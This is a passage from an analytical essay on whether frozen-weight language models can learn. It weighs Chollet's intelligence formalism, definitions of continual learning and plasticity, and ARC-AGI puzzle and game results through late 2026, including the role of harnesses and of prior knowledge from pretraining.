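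This experiment is the most direct evidence on whether freezing the weights prevents learning, and for this task freezing doesn't prevent it. The experiment is narrow, since a straight line through a grid is easy to learn and the models were small. Some newer and larger models did worse than Llama3-8B, so the result doesn't establish a general rule about the two methods. The experiment also compares the methods only while the examples remain in the context.

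de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested harder tasks and reached a more critical verdict. He accepts that in-context learning fits a standard mathematical definition of learning, known as probably approximately correct learning. Roughly, a system learns a task in this sense if, given enough examples, it will very probably make few errors on new cases. The definition does not mention weights. His doubts are about how well the models do it.

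joshuaberkowitz.us' *Is In-Context Learning*, a summary of the paper's first version, describes the set-up. Four language models attempted nine tasks with strict rules, with up to 100 examples in the context, and the test cases departed from the examples by increasing amounts. Accuracy rose with more examples. With enough of them the wording of the instructions hardly mattered, and even scrambled instructions came close to working as well as normal ones. But average accuracy varied widely, from 94% on matching patterns to 61% on a task called Reversal, and to about 16% at best on sums at a vending machine. On Reversal, it fell sharply as the test cases moved away from the examples, and extra examples did not prevent this. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, both much simpler, sometimes beat the language models on average.

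De Wynter concludes from this that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and have only a limited ability to generalize to unseen tasks. The conclusion is reasonable for the models he tested, which TechTalks (2025) lists as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. But all four are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a frozen model can do today. It is also hard to attribute the poor generalization to frozen weights, because networks that learn by changing their weights often fail on cases unlike their training data too, as OpenAI Five did against unusual opponents. De Wynter found that some frozen models learned some tasks poorly, which is compatible with frozen models being able to learn.

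### The model as learner and the model as finished product

Chollet's formalism separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the skill program, which the intelligent system writes to perform one task. A frozen language model playing the tile game fits either description, which makes it hard to settle step 2 with this distinction.

| Part of the formalism | If the model is the learner | If the model is the finished product |
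|---|---|---|
| Intelligent system | The weights together with the context | The training procedure |
| State that learning updates | The context | The weights |
| How the update works | Each screen, move and result joins the context | Training adjusts the weights |
| Skill program | The model with its context as it stands at one moment | The released model |
| Working memory of the skill program | Anything added after that moment | The whole context |

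If the model is the learner, it acquires a skill during the first session, and step 2 is false. Testers could save the context after the fortieth move and give the model an identical copy of it at the start of each of a series of new levels. The skill gained would be the difference between the model's average score with that context and its average score with an empty one. The model's intelligence would then depend on its priors and on how much experience it had needed to gain that skill.

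If the model is the finished product, step 2 is true no matter how well the model plays. Chollet includes "the ability to adapt to novel situations within the task" among the capabilities of a skill program. Working out the red and blue tiles would then be something the program could already do, and any credit for intelligence would go to the training procedure.

The critic has good grounds in Chollet's text for treating the model as a product. Chollet counts a finished game-playing network as a skill program, and he calls skill programs the "non-intelligent output artifact" of intelligence. A released language model has also finished training and now only runs. Its context does not rule out classifying it as a skill program, because a skill program may have a working memory.

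But the network in his example plays one game, and a skill program is by definition a program for one task. Nobody trained the language model on the tile game. To call the model a skill program, the critic has to treat everything anyone might ask of it as a single task, in which an unfamiliar game and an unfamiliar language are just two situations. The same reasoning would make a person a product of evolution with a very large working memory. Chollet instead counts what evolution gave people as priors and regards the person as the learner, so on his account a person sitting a real exam is still learning.

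Kim (2025), in slides introducing Chollet's paper, treats both a training algorithm and a language model as intelligent systems under Chollet's scheme. The training algorithm outputs an image classifier, and the language model outputs a procedure for addition that it works out from its context. This seems right. The network trained by Wang and colleagues is the product of one learning process and carries out another, so a product of learning can also be a learner.

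Adding text to a context can count as updating a state, even if the model does all the processing later, when it reads the text. De Wynter raises a version of the objection that such an update is too trivial when he notes that in-context learning does not explicitly encode what the model observes. But the formalism does not require a learner to process its data immediately. The nearest-neighbour program that Chollet uses to illustrate good preparation for new cases stores its training points unchanged and processes them only when it receives a query.

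On balance, the model is better described as the learner when it meets a task nobody prepared it for, and as a product when it does something it practised in training. The formula already accounts for this difference because high priors lower the score, so calling the model a learner gives it no credit for what it already knew.

### Learning relative to a set of basic behaviours

Abel, Precup and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that a similar choice arises for any agent. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they set out to define the phrase "never stops learning" precisely. They define an agent as a function from history to action probabilities and see no real distinction between an agent and a fixed policy that takes history into account, so learning cannot mean that the function changes.

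Instead, they pick a set of basic behaviours, called a basis, and describe the agent as switching among them in response to what happens. The agent learns continually, relative to that basis, if no course of events would make it settle on one basic behaviour for good.

For the slot-machine player, one possible basis contains two behaviours, "always pull left" and "always pull right". Relative to this basis, the player learns continually if both machines sometimes win and sometimes lose, because a long enough run of losses could always make it switch. If the basis contains the counting rule itself, the same player follows that one behaviour from the first pull to the last, so it never switches and does no continual learning.

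The same goes for a frozen language model. One basis that Abel and colleagues discuss contains every possible setting of a network's weights, and a training method moves from one setting to another. Relative to that basis, a frozen model has stopped learning. If the basis instead consists of simple responses to the current screen, such as "step on red tiles" and "avoid blue ones", the model in the tile game switches among them as its record grows. While it keeps switching, it is learning in their sense, though it can't continue forever because its context fills up.

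Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has infinitely many bases from which one can describe it as switching. They ask whether this makes their definition empty, and they think it does not. They suspect that any definition of continual learning needs some arbitrary reference point, and they argue that practical limits, such as available computing power and the kind of network engineers can build, constrain the choice of basis.

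The practical argument gives an engineer designing a training method good reason to use the weights as the basis. It gives a critic of frozen models less reason to do so. A basis made of ways of playing is better suited to finding out whether a system can pick up an unfamiliar game, because that question is about how the system plays. If the critic insists on using the weights, the conclusion that frozen models do not learn follows from that choice, without any evidence about what the models can do.

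Their experiment shows when it matters that an agent keeps switching. An agent moved around a grid with ten possible layouts of walls and rewards, and at each step there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the layout would change at random. A version that kept updating its estimates at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose updates gradually shrank to zero. But the second version had no other memory in which to record that the layout had changed, so it is a poor stand-in for a model that can still read its context.

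In later work, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, dropped the basis and measured plasticity, or how far an agent's observations influence its actions. Neuroscientists usually mean by plasticity that experience alters the connections in a brain. This measure looks only at behaviour. In its simplest form it adds up, over the steps i, how much the observations O reduce uncertainty about each action A, given the earlier actions:

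plasticity = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Here I is mutual information, measured in bits. If an agent watches a coin flip and then presses left or right according to the result, the coin contributes one bit at each press. An agent that always presses left scores zero, and so does one whose actions depend only on how many steps have passed. A frozen language model scores above zero in most settings, because what it reads affects its actions.

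That is a weak test of learning, since a thermostat passes it. As Abel and colleagues point out, the measure also gives every agent zero plasticity in an environment with no randomness, because the agent's own actions already determine everything it will observe. Oddly, a person who worked out a perfectly predictable version of the tile game would therefore score zero. If the game instead chose at random, at the start, whether red or blue tiles opened the doors, a player who found out which and acted on it would score above zero.

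Abel and colleagues mention that one could instead measure how much observations influence an agent's internal parameters or memory. In a frozen model, observations would influence the context but not the weights. Choosing which of the two to measure is another form of the choice between weights and behaviour.

The measure is more useful for tracking influence over time, because it can relate observations from one period to actions in another. If a room's temperature changes at random, a reading affects what the thermostat does now but not what it does an hour later. In the randomized tile game, what a frozen model sees in its first ten moves still affects its choices thirty moves later, which is much closer to what people mean by learning. If the model keeps no notes, nothing it sees in the first session affects what it does in the second.

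## What the ARC tests found when frozen models took them

The ARC tests give a system puzzles and games it has not seen before, so they show how much a frozen model can learn from its context. Early language models failed almost completely. By November 2026 a frozen model had reached the maximum score on the newest version, though only with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning. People disagree about how much of the credit belongs to the model rather than the software, and about what a high score proves.

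### Puzzles and games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions, has a few worked examples. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs and apply it to a new input.

Suppose the inputs contain green outlines on a black background, and the outputs are the same except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. Outlines with a gap stay empty, so the rule is to fill only the closed ones. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but combines several rules. In a harder version of the same puzzle, a key in the corner of the grid might show which fill colour to use for each number of dots inside an outline. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 for one from ARC-AGI-2.

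*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that each of these puzzles has one correct answer and that the examples contain everything needed to find it, so a system can solve them without exploring. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, removes that limitation by replacing the puzzles with games.

These games are much like the one with the red and blue tiles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover even what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one. In the game ls20, someone pressing keys at random would win the first level once in 355 attempts.

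Later levels build on earlier ones, but they can also show that a player learned the wrong lesson. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that cleared the first level of a game called wa30 on the theory that the game contained pushable boxes. The agent relied on the same theory in the second level and failed. At each new level, a player has to decide which of its discoveries are rules of the whole game and which were true only of the previous level.

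The designers checked that the games differed from one another with a test that resembled Chollet's mathematics. They counted two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined. They published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people completed. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one.

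### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 scores action efficiency, a system's moves compared with those of first-time human players, one level at a time. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of moves the system took to complete it, then

level score = (h / a)²

In the technical report's example, the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 100. It scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* adds that a system taking 20 moves would score 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous for such inefficient play. An uncompleted level scores zero, and no level can score more than 1.15, so one lucky shortcut cannot distort the result. (The formula printed in the technical report squares this cap as well, which would allow 1.32, but the report's text and the later documentation both give 1.15.)

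Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×1 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 = 7/15, or about 47%

The final score is the average over all the games. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. In an official run, ARC Prize would have stopped the system in the 100-move example after 50 moves and given the level a score of zero.

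The human baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important. The change probably explains why sources give different first scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25% at launch, while the revised technical report gives it 0.50%.

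People who gave up on a level do not affect its baseline, so a score of 100% is a higher standard than "human level" suggests. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

### From 0% to 95% on the puzzles

The first results on ARC-AGI-1 supported the critics of frozen models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, reached about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

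The next advance came from test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle's worked examples. One entry that used it scored 53.5% on the private puzzles in the 2024 competition, while ordinary language models were scoring 5%. This seemed to show that a model has to change its weights to handle something new.

That impression lasted only until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within ARC Prize's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). He wrote that o3 showed an ability to adapt to novel tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown, and that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. Six months earlier, he had told Patel that evidence of adaptation to new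 tasks would change his mind. He changed his view of the models but kept his definition, and he warned that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI."

OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, which were available for that purpose, so it was familiar with the format. But *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the advance mainly to reasoning during the test. It notes that in March 2026, the newest models that answered without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Both kinds of model have fixed weights while in use. They differ in how much they write into their own context before answering, so the early failures are poor evidence that frozen weights were the obstacle.

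o3 still had narrow limits. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that o3 at its medium setting scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second, where the designers treat anything under 5% as noise. Changing the weights gave no protection against the harder puzzles either. The ARChitects, a leading team in the 2024 competition that used test-time training, fell from 56% to 2.5%.

NVIDIA's team won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. It generated practice puzzles and used test-time training on a small model with four billion weights. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best entries that year repeatedly proposed, checked and revised solutions. Large commercial models then overtook them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. These scores show that a frozen model can solve the puzzles, but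 comparing them with the competition scores does not isolate the effect of test-time training, because the competition entries had to run on limited hardware. ARC Prize suspects that extensive training on similar puzzles contributed to the high scores.

### From 0.5% to 100% on the games

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, none of the leading models could play it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's later GPT-5.5. By September the best score was close to 100%.

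The table below gives scores on the hidden games. ARC Prize uses two harnesses, a standard one that is the same for every company and a provider adapter that uses the model maker's own method of preserving earlier work. Most of the figures come from ARC Prize, but the standard scores for October and November come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Faisal gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2, while Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79%.

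| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

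ARC Prize's general results table does not list the harness used. The last column is based on the assumption that the high figures in ARC Prize's table for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from the adapter, as those for the other models do.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It also reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. In one game, its notes listed the current level, the direction a central hub was facing, the length of each mechanism, and which controls performed which operations. Astra had to learn these details of the game by playing it.

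Not every frozen model can do this. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, and Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17% in October. Models with fixed weights range from almost nothing to full marks, so fixed weights alone cannot explain a low score. The scores below 1% in March turned out to reflect the limits of the models available then, although it was reasonable at the time to read them as the limit of what frozen models can learn.

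### What each harness keeps between moves

A model can play only through software, called a harness, that shows it the grid and passes on its moves, so each of these scores measures the model and harness together.

ARC Prize made its standard harness deliberately plain. A short prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model can therefore leave itself notes. But reasoning models do most of their thinking in private before they reply, and the harness that OpenAI examined in July deleted this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part.

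OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking in the context from one move to the next, and compaction summarises a long record instead of discarding its oldest part. Together they raised the model's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn.

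ARC Prize's provider adapter does much the same. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts long records. Astra's score on the hidden games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest why the adapter helps so much. With the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. The maximum-effort run also cost less, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because the model finished in fewer moves. With the adapter, it scored over 98% at every setting from medium upwards. Extra effort probably helps more with the standard harness because the model loses its reasoning and has to rebuild its understanding of the game before each move. With the adapter, it keeps its reasoning and has much less to rebuild.

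Letting each company use its own method makes their results harder to compare. Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" in comments quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

The scores do not support the stronger conclusion in the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a bigger gain than Astra got from the adapter. The adapter also contains no information about the games and only gives the model back what it has already worked out. Astra does worse without the adapter, as a student would if an examiner took away their rough paper after every line, but this does not show that the adapter was solving the games.

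### Harnesses built for the games

Some harnesses contain help with the games, and ARC Prize excludes them from its official scores. Its technical report describes one that Duke University researchers developed using a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another, bp35, the model scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses mostly measure the intelligence of the people who design them. To make the same point about the public games, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves.

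Other teams have since reached high scores on the public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 13.3% with the standard harness. The NVIDIA harness gives the model a memory and requires it to predict the effect of each batch of moves before playing them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, and a combination of two Claude models scored 99%. Part of that score came from replaying any game on which the system had scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

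Neither team changed the model's weights. Their harnesses mostly supply a general method of writing down a hypothesis and testing it before relying on it. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently had the ability to play these games in July but rarely used it without prompting. A person who learns well only when told to check each guess is a less independent learner than one who checks without being told, so these scores are weaker evidence about the model than Astra's are. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and harness designers can study them first.

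### An open model that kept its own files

Nobody outside OpenAI can see everything that happens behind Astra's interface, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that commercial models might be using their own tools there. Competition entries are more transparent because they run offline on hardware the organisers specify, and many use models whose weights anyone can download.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes such an entry in the 2026 competition. It used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. In the games, the agents learned only through their context and their own files:

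1. An agent tried a short batch of moves to test an idea about the rules.
2. It recorded in a file which rules it had confirmed and which ideas it had ruled out, and saved any script it might want to use again.
3. When its context filled up, it started a new one and continued from the files.

The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, and a related system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, and the system had no separately trained strategy for exploring. After six hours, one of the selected ARC-AGI-3 submissions switched to a second set of weights that Frieder had improved by reinforcement learning. This second set was also fixed in advance, but because of the switch, the submission was not strictly frozen for the whole run.

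This is nearly the most direct evidence possible that a system can learn an unfamiliar game without storing what it learns in its weights, but it does not show how much the files contributed. As the title suggests, Frieder attributes the score to many choices working together, including how the model was compressed and how fast it ran, rather than to any single component.

The official results came out on 4 December. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, up from 24% the previous year. Tufa Labs had already won a prize for the best entry up to the end of June, with a small open model that played by writing and running code. First prize for a research paper went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code,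 so methods for keeping and using a record did well in the competition too. No entry met the conditions for the $700,000 ARC-AGI-3 grand prize.

### Who did the learning

If acquiring a skill means gaining an ability during a session, the results refute step 2 of the argument against frozen models, the claim that a frozen model acquires no new skills. Astra started each game without knowing its controls, rules or goal, got better by playing, and finished almost every level in fewer moves than a typical successful person. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, so this result is more relevant to step 1 than another high exam score would be.

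But counting moves measures only one kind of efficiency. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, while the designers chose games that a person could finish in about 20 minutes. The score also doesn't measure how much the model's training had prepared it for such games, and Chollet's formula would count that preparation against the model.

A critic might reply that the model and harness learned together, and that the model alone learned nothing. Step 2 would then be true only of weights with no record of earlier moves. Nobody could expect those weights to learn a game, since a person who forgot each move as soon as they made it would also fail.

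The boundary between a model and its harness is also unclear. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that chain-of-thought, step-by-step reasoning before answering, began as an outside technique for getting better answers from GPT-3. OpenAI later built it into o1. ARC Prize expected the best general ideas from harnesses to follow the same path. Retained reasoning already has, at least in OpenAI's products, where it is an ordinary setting. If the same ability can be part of the harness one year and part of the model the next, the boundary cannot distinguish intelligent systems from unintelligent ones.

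It does matter whether a model gets general support or help with a particular test. Keeping a model's own reasoning would help it with almost any long task, while a strategy written by someone who has studied the games helps mainly with those games. ARC Prize made this distinction in March, when it said that a future AGI would not need outside help designed for each new task. By that standard, only the provider adapter counts as general support, not the Duke harness.

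### What a high score proves

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the results were impressive and was pleased that a model had built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. He denied that this proved AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He thought Astra, like other recent models, would do best where a computer can check the answer.

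ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle that question, because its games are small, closed worlds. The player sees the whole grid, has only a few possible moves, and learns immediately whether a level is complete. A new job has none of these features. The goal may be vague, colleagues may disagree about it, and a mistake may be discovered only months later. A system could learn every ARC game efficiently and still learn badly in such conditions.

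The earlier argument from low scores still fails, despite Marcus's caution. Before the results came in, ARC Prize said that beating ARC-AGI-3 would require human efficiency on hidden games the system had never seen. GPT-6.2 Astra met that standard on the semi-private set with the adapter. Anyone who took the scores below 1% as evidence that frozen models cannot learn new tasks efficiently should accept the score of 100% as evidence that some of them can. Someone who thinks the games were always too narrow to measure general intelligence can consistently dismiss both scores, but then needs other evidence that frozen models lack it.

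## Whether pretraining counts as prior knowledge

Chollet's formula counts a system's preparation against it, and a frozen language model brings everything it learned in pretraining to each new task. Its score therefore depends on whether we start measuring its learning at the test or months earlier, when its weights were still random.

### Where to start the clock

Suppose we measure learning from the first worked example of a puzzle. The released model is then the initial learner, and any part of the solution already in its weights counts as priors. This is the most literal reading, because Chollet defines priors by the system's state at the start of the training phase, and for an ARC puzzle the training phase is the worked examples. It is also harsh, because generalization difficulty cannot exceed 1 − P, so high priors (P) cap the score.

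If measurement starts before pretraining, the network initially contains almost nothing of the solution, and pretraining counts as experience. If the network has to see relevant information many times, each time counts. This fits Chollet's objection to gaining skill through sheer volume of training data. It fits his formalism less well, because the learner there starts each task blank. Counting pretraining as experience would need an extension to lifelong learning that he does not work out.

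One can also regard pretraining as the process that formed the learner. Chollet separates priors about how to learn from knowledge of the world. He writes that priors about how to learn "are intelligence", so a test should not correct for them. If pretraining taught a model to check a proposed rule against every example, that habit would be part of the ability being tested.

A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the shortest solution to a puzzle is 1,000 bits long. A model starts the test with 700 of those bits, 400 from general methods of learning and 300 from knowledge of grid puzzles, and gets the other 300 from the worked examples. The last column gives the highest score the formula allows when value and skill are both 1.

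| How pretraining counts | P | E | Highest possible GD | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As prior knowledge | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| As experience, if the network learned each fact at first sight | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| As experience, if it needed to see each pretraining fact ten times | 0 | 7.3 | 1 | 0.14 |
| As forming the learner, so that only knowledge counts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.17 |

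The model is the same in every row and solves the puzzle equally well, yet the highest possible score varies by a factor of about eight. Starting the clock earlier would raise the score of a network that learned everything from a single exposure, because the highest possible score depends on priors and not on experience. Real networks need a lot of repetition, so it would probably lower their scores. The last row leaves general methods out of both P and GD, as Chollet's prose suggests but his printed formula does not.

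If we count pretraining as experience, we are scoring the training procedure. The dispute is about the released model, so we should count experience only from the start of the test. It is harder to decide how much of what the model brings to the test is knowledge and how much is method.

### Method and knowledge

Chollet's examples of priors about learning are very general. They include assumptions that information is modular and hierarchical, and assumptions about causes and about continuity in space and time. But in a footnote he calls the distinction between these priors and knowledge "subjective", because knowledge also helps people acquire skills. A defender of frozen models could exploit this by classifying everything a model learned as a prior about learning.

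Considering how widely a piece of knowledge helps seems the best way to limit that move. The habit of checking a rule against every example helps with puzzles, foreign languages and accounting, so it can reasonably be counted as part of the learner. Knowing that ARC puzzles often involve symmetry helps mainly with ARC, so it looks like preparation for the test.

Experiments on small networks confirm that pretraining can produce a faster learner. Several use the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's network, which improves a draft answer over as many as 16 steps. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that a pretrained TRM learned unseen puzzles much faster than one trained from scratch. A version that scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles reached 6.67% on hidden ones after further training within the competition's computing limits. Both rounds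 of training used ARC puzzles, so the experiment can't show whether the pretrained network learned faster because it had better methods or because it knew more about ARC.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on the network's design. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) gave TRM and another small system, VARC, equivalent amounts of training before and during the test. Without pretraining, TRM did far worse, while VARC remained competitive. An equivalent experiment on a frontier model would retrain it without any ARC-like material and measure how much its score fell, but most researchers can't afford to retrain such a model.

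Evolution prepared human learners in a way comparable to pretraining, though Chollet thinks evolution could pass on only a little information, and only about features of the world that stay stable for a very long time.

### Signs that models already know ARC

A person taking an ARC test sees coloured squares, but a language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9. The colours are only a display convention, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, correctly described a magenta square on a green target, although ARC Prize's prompts mention neither ARC nor its colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data very probably contained a good deal of ARC material.

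A model trained on enough text about ARC to learn the colour code has probably also learned what ARC's rules tend to be like, which helps it solve the puzzles. The colour code itself barely helps, since a rule about filling closed outlines works just as well with 4 as with yellow. Suppose a solver starts with about a million equally likely rules. It needs 20 bits of information to pick out the right one. If earlier practice has narrowed the field to a thousand, it needs only ten, so by Chollet's measure it began with half the solution.

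ARC Prize keeps the official test puzzles private, so a model cannot simply have memorized their answers. But the private puzzles resemble the public ones, and ARC Prize believes models now benefit from this resemblance. It cannot tell whether developers intended this or how much the resemblance has raised scores. It still regards the progress as real, because the models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from anything they know.

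Each private ARC puzzle is therefore new to frontier models, but the type of puzzle probably isn't. Chollet also wanted tasks to be new to a system's developers, who have had the public puzzles since 2019. The evidence from the colours applies only to the puzzles, not to the games of ARC-AGI-3. The games are newer and came with only 25 public examples, but developers could have built their own practice games, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

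Vakde, who develops small ARC systems, goes further in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, arguing that language models are learning to solve ARC puzzles and not to reason in general. The argument relies on the release of ARC-AGI-2, when models that had done well on the first version scored almost zero. That is fair evidence that their ability was narrow at the time. Vakde attributes their later recovery to developers training them on large amounts of synthetic ARC data, but this is a guess.

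The small network TRM is a clearer example of skill gained through more training and data, because its training is public. It originally scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports about 15% on the public puzzles after training for twice as long with an extra set of ARC-style data. A ranking by score would place the second version well above the first, even though the design was the same.

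### Systems that start with little

Other researchers have tested how far a system can get with almost no preparation. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights, trains on that puzzle's worked examples and then produces an answer. Training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a short description has captured the rule. According to ARC Prize, CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with 76,000 weights, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card.

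TRM has about seven million weights by the usual count and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a simplified version that reached 50%. Vakde objects that the usual count leaves out more than 100 million trained embedding weights, and that these make TRM more like a lookup table. If so, seven million is the wrong number to cite as proof that TRM started with little.

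Vakde's own system is a small transformer that also trains from scratch. It learns from about 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them. This training data includes the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the answers. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Training and testing together cost 67 cents, and the model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

Some people complained that this was training on the test. Vakde, commenting online as evilmathkid, compared it to carrying a textbook into the exam and learning the subject there. All of the training fits within the 12 hours the ARC competition allows, so the time limit covers everything the model learns, which nobody can arrange for a frontier model. But when Vakde trained the model on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does, the score fell to 20%, so more than half of the original score depended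 on information from other puzzles.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its designer may have built in a good deal of information about the problem, which also counts as prior knowledge. The model normally uses a three-dimensional code for the position of each cell, and its score fell to 24% when Vakde substituted a one-dimensional code.

AlexNot relies on built-in knowledge even more openly. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes how it works without a neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the worked examples, keeping and altering the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Its priors are close to those the test assumes people have, and Chollet recommended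 building such knowledge into AI systems.

In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, according to Faisal. That beat the previous year's winning score, which came from a pretrained model with four billion weights. The smaller model's score was still far below the 87.22% that Frieder reached on the same leaderboard with a pretrained model more than 2,000 times its size.

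| System | Weights | What it learned from | Cost or hardware | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | One puzzle at a time | 20 minutes per puzzle on one card | 20% | 4% |
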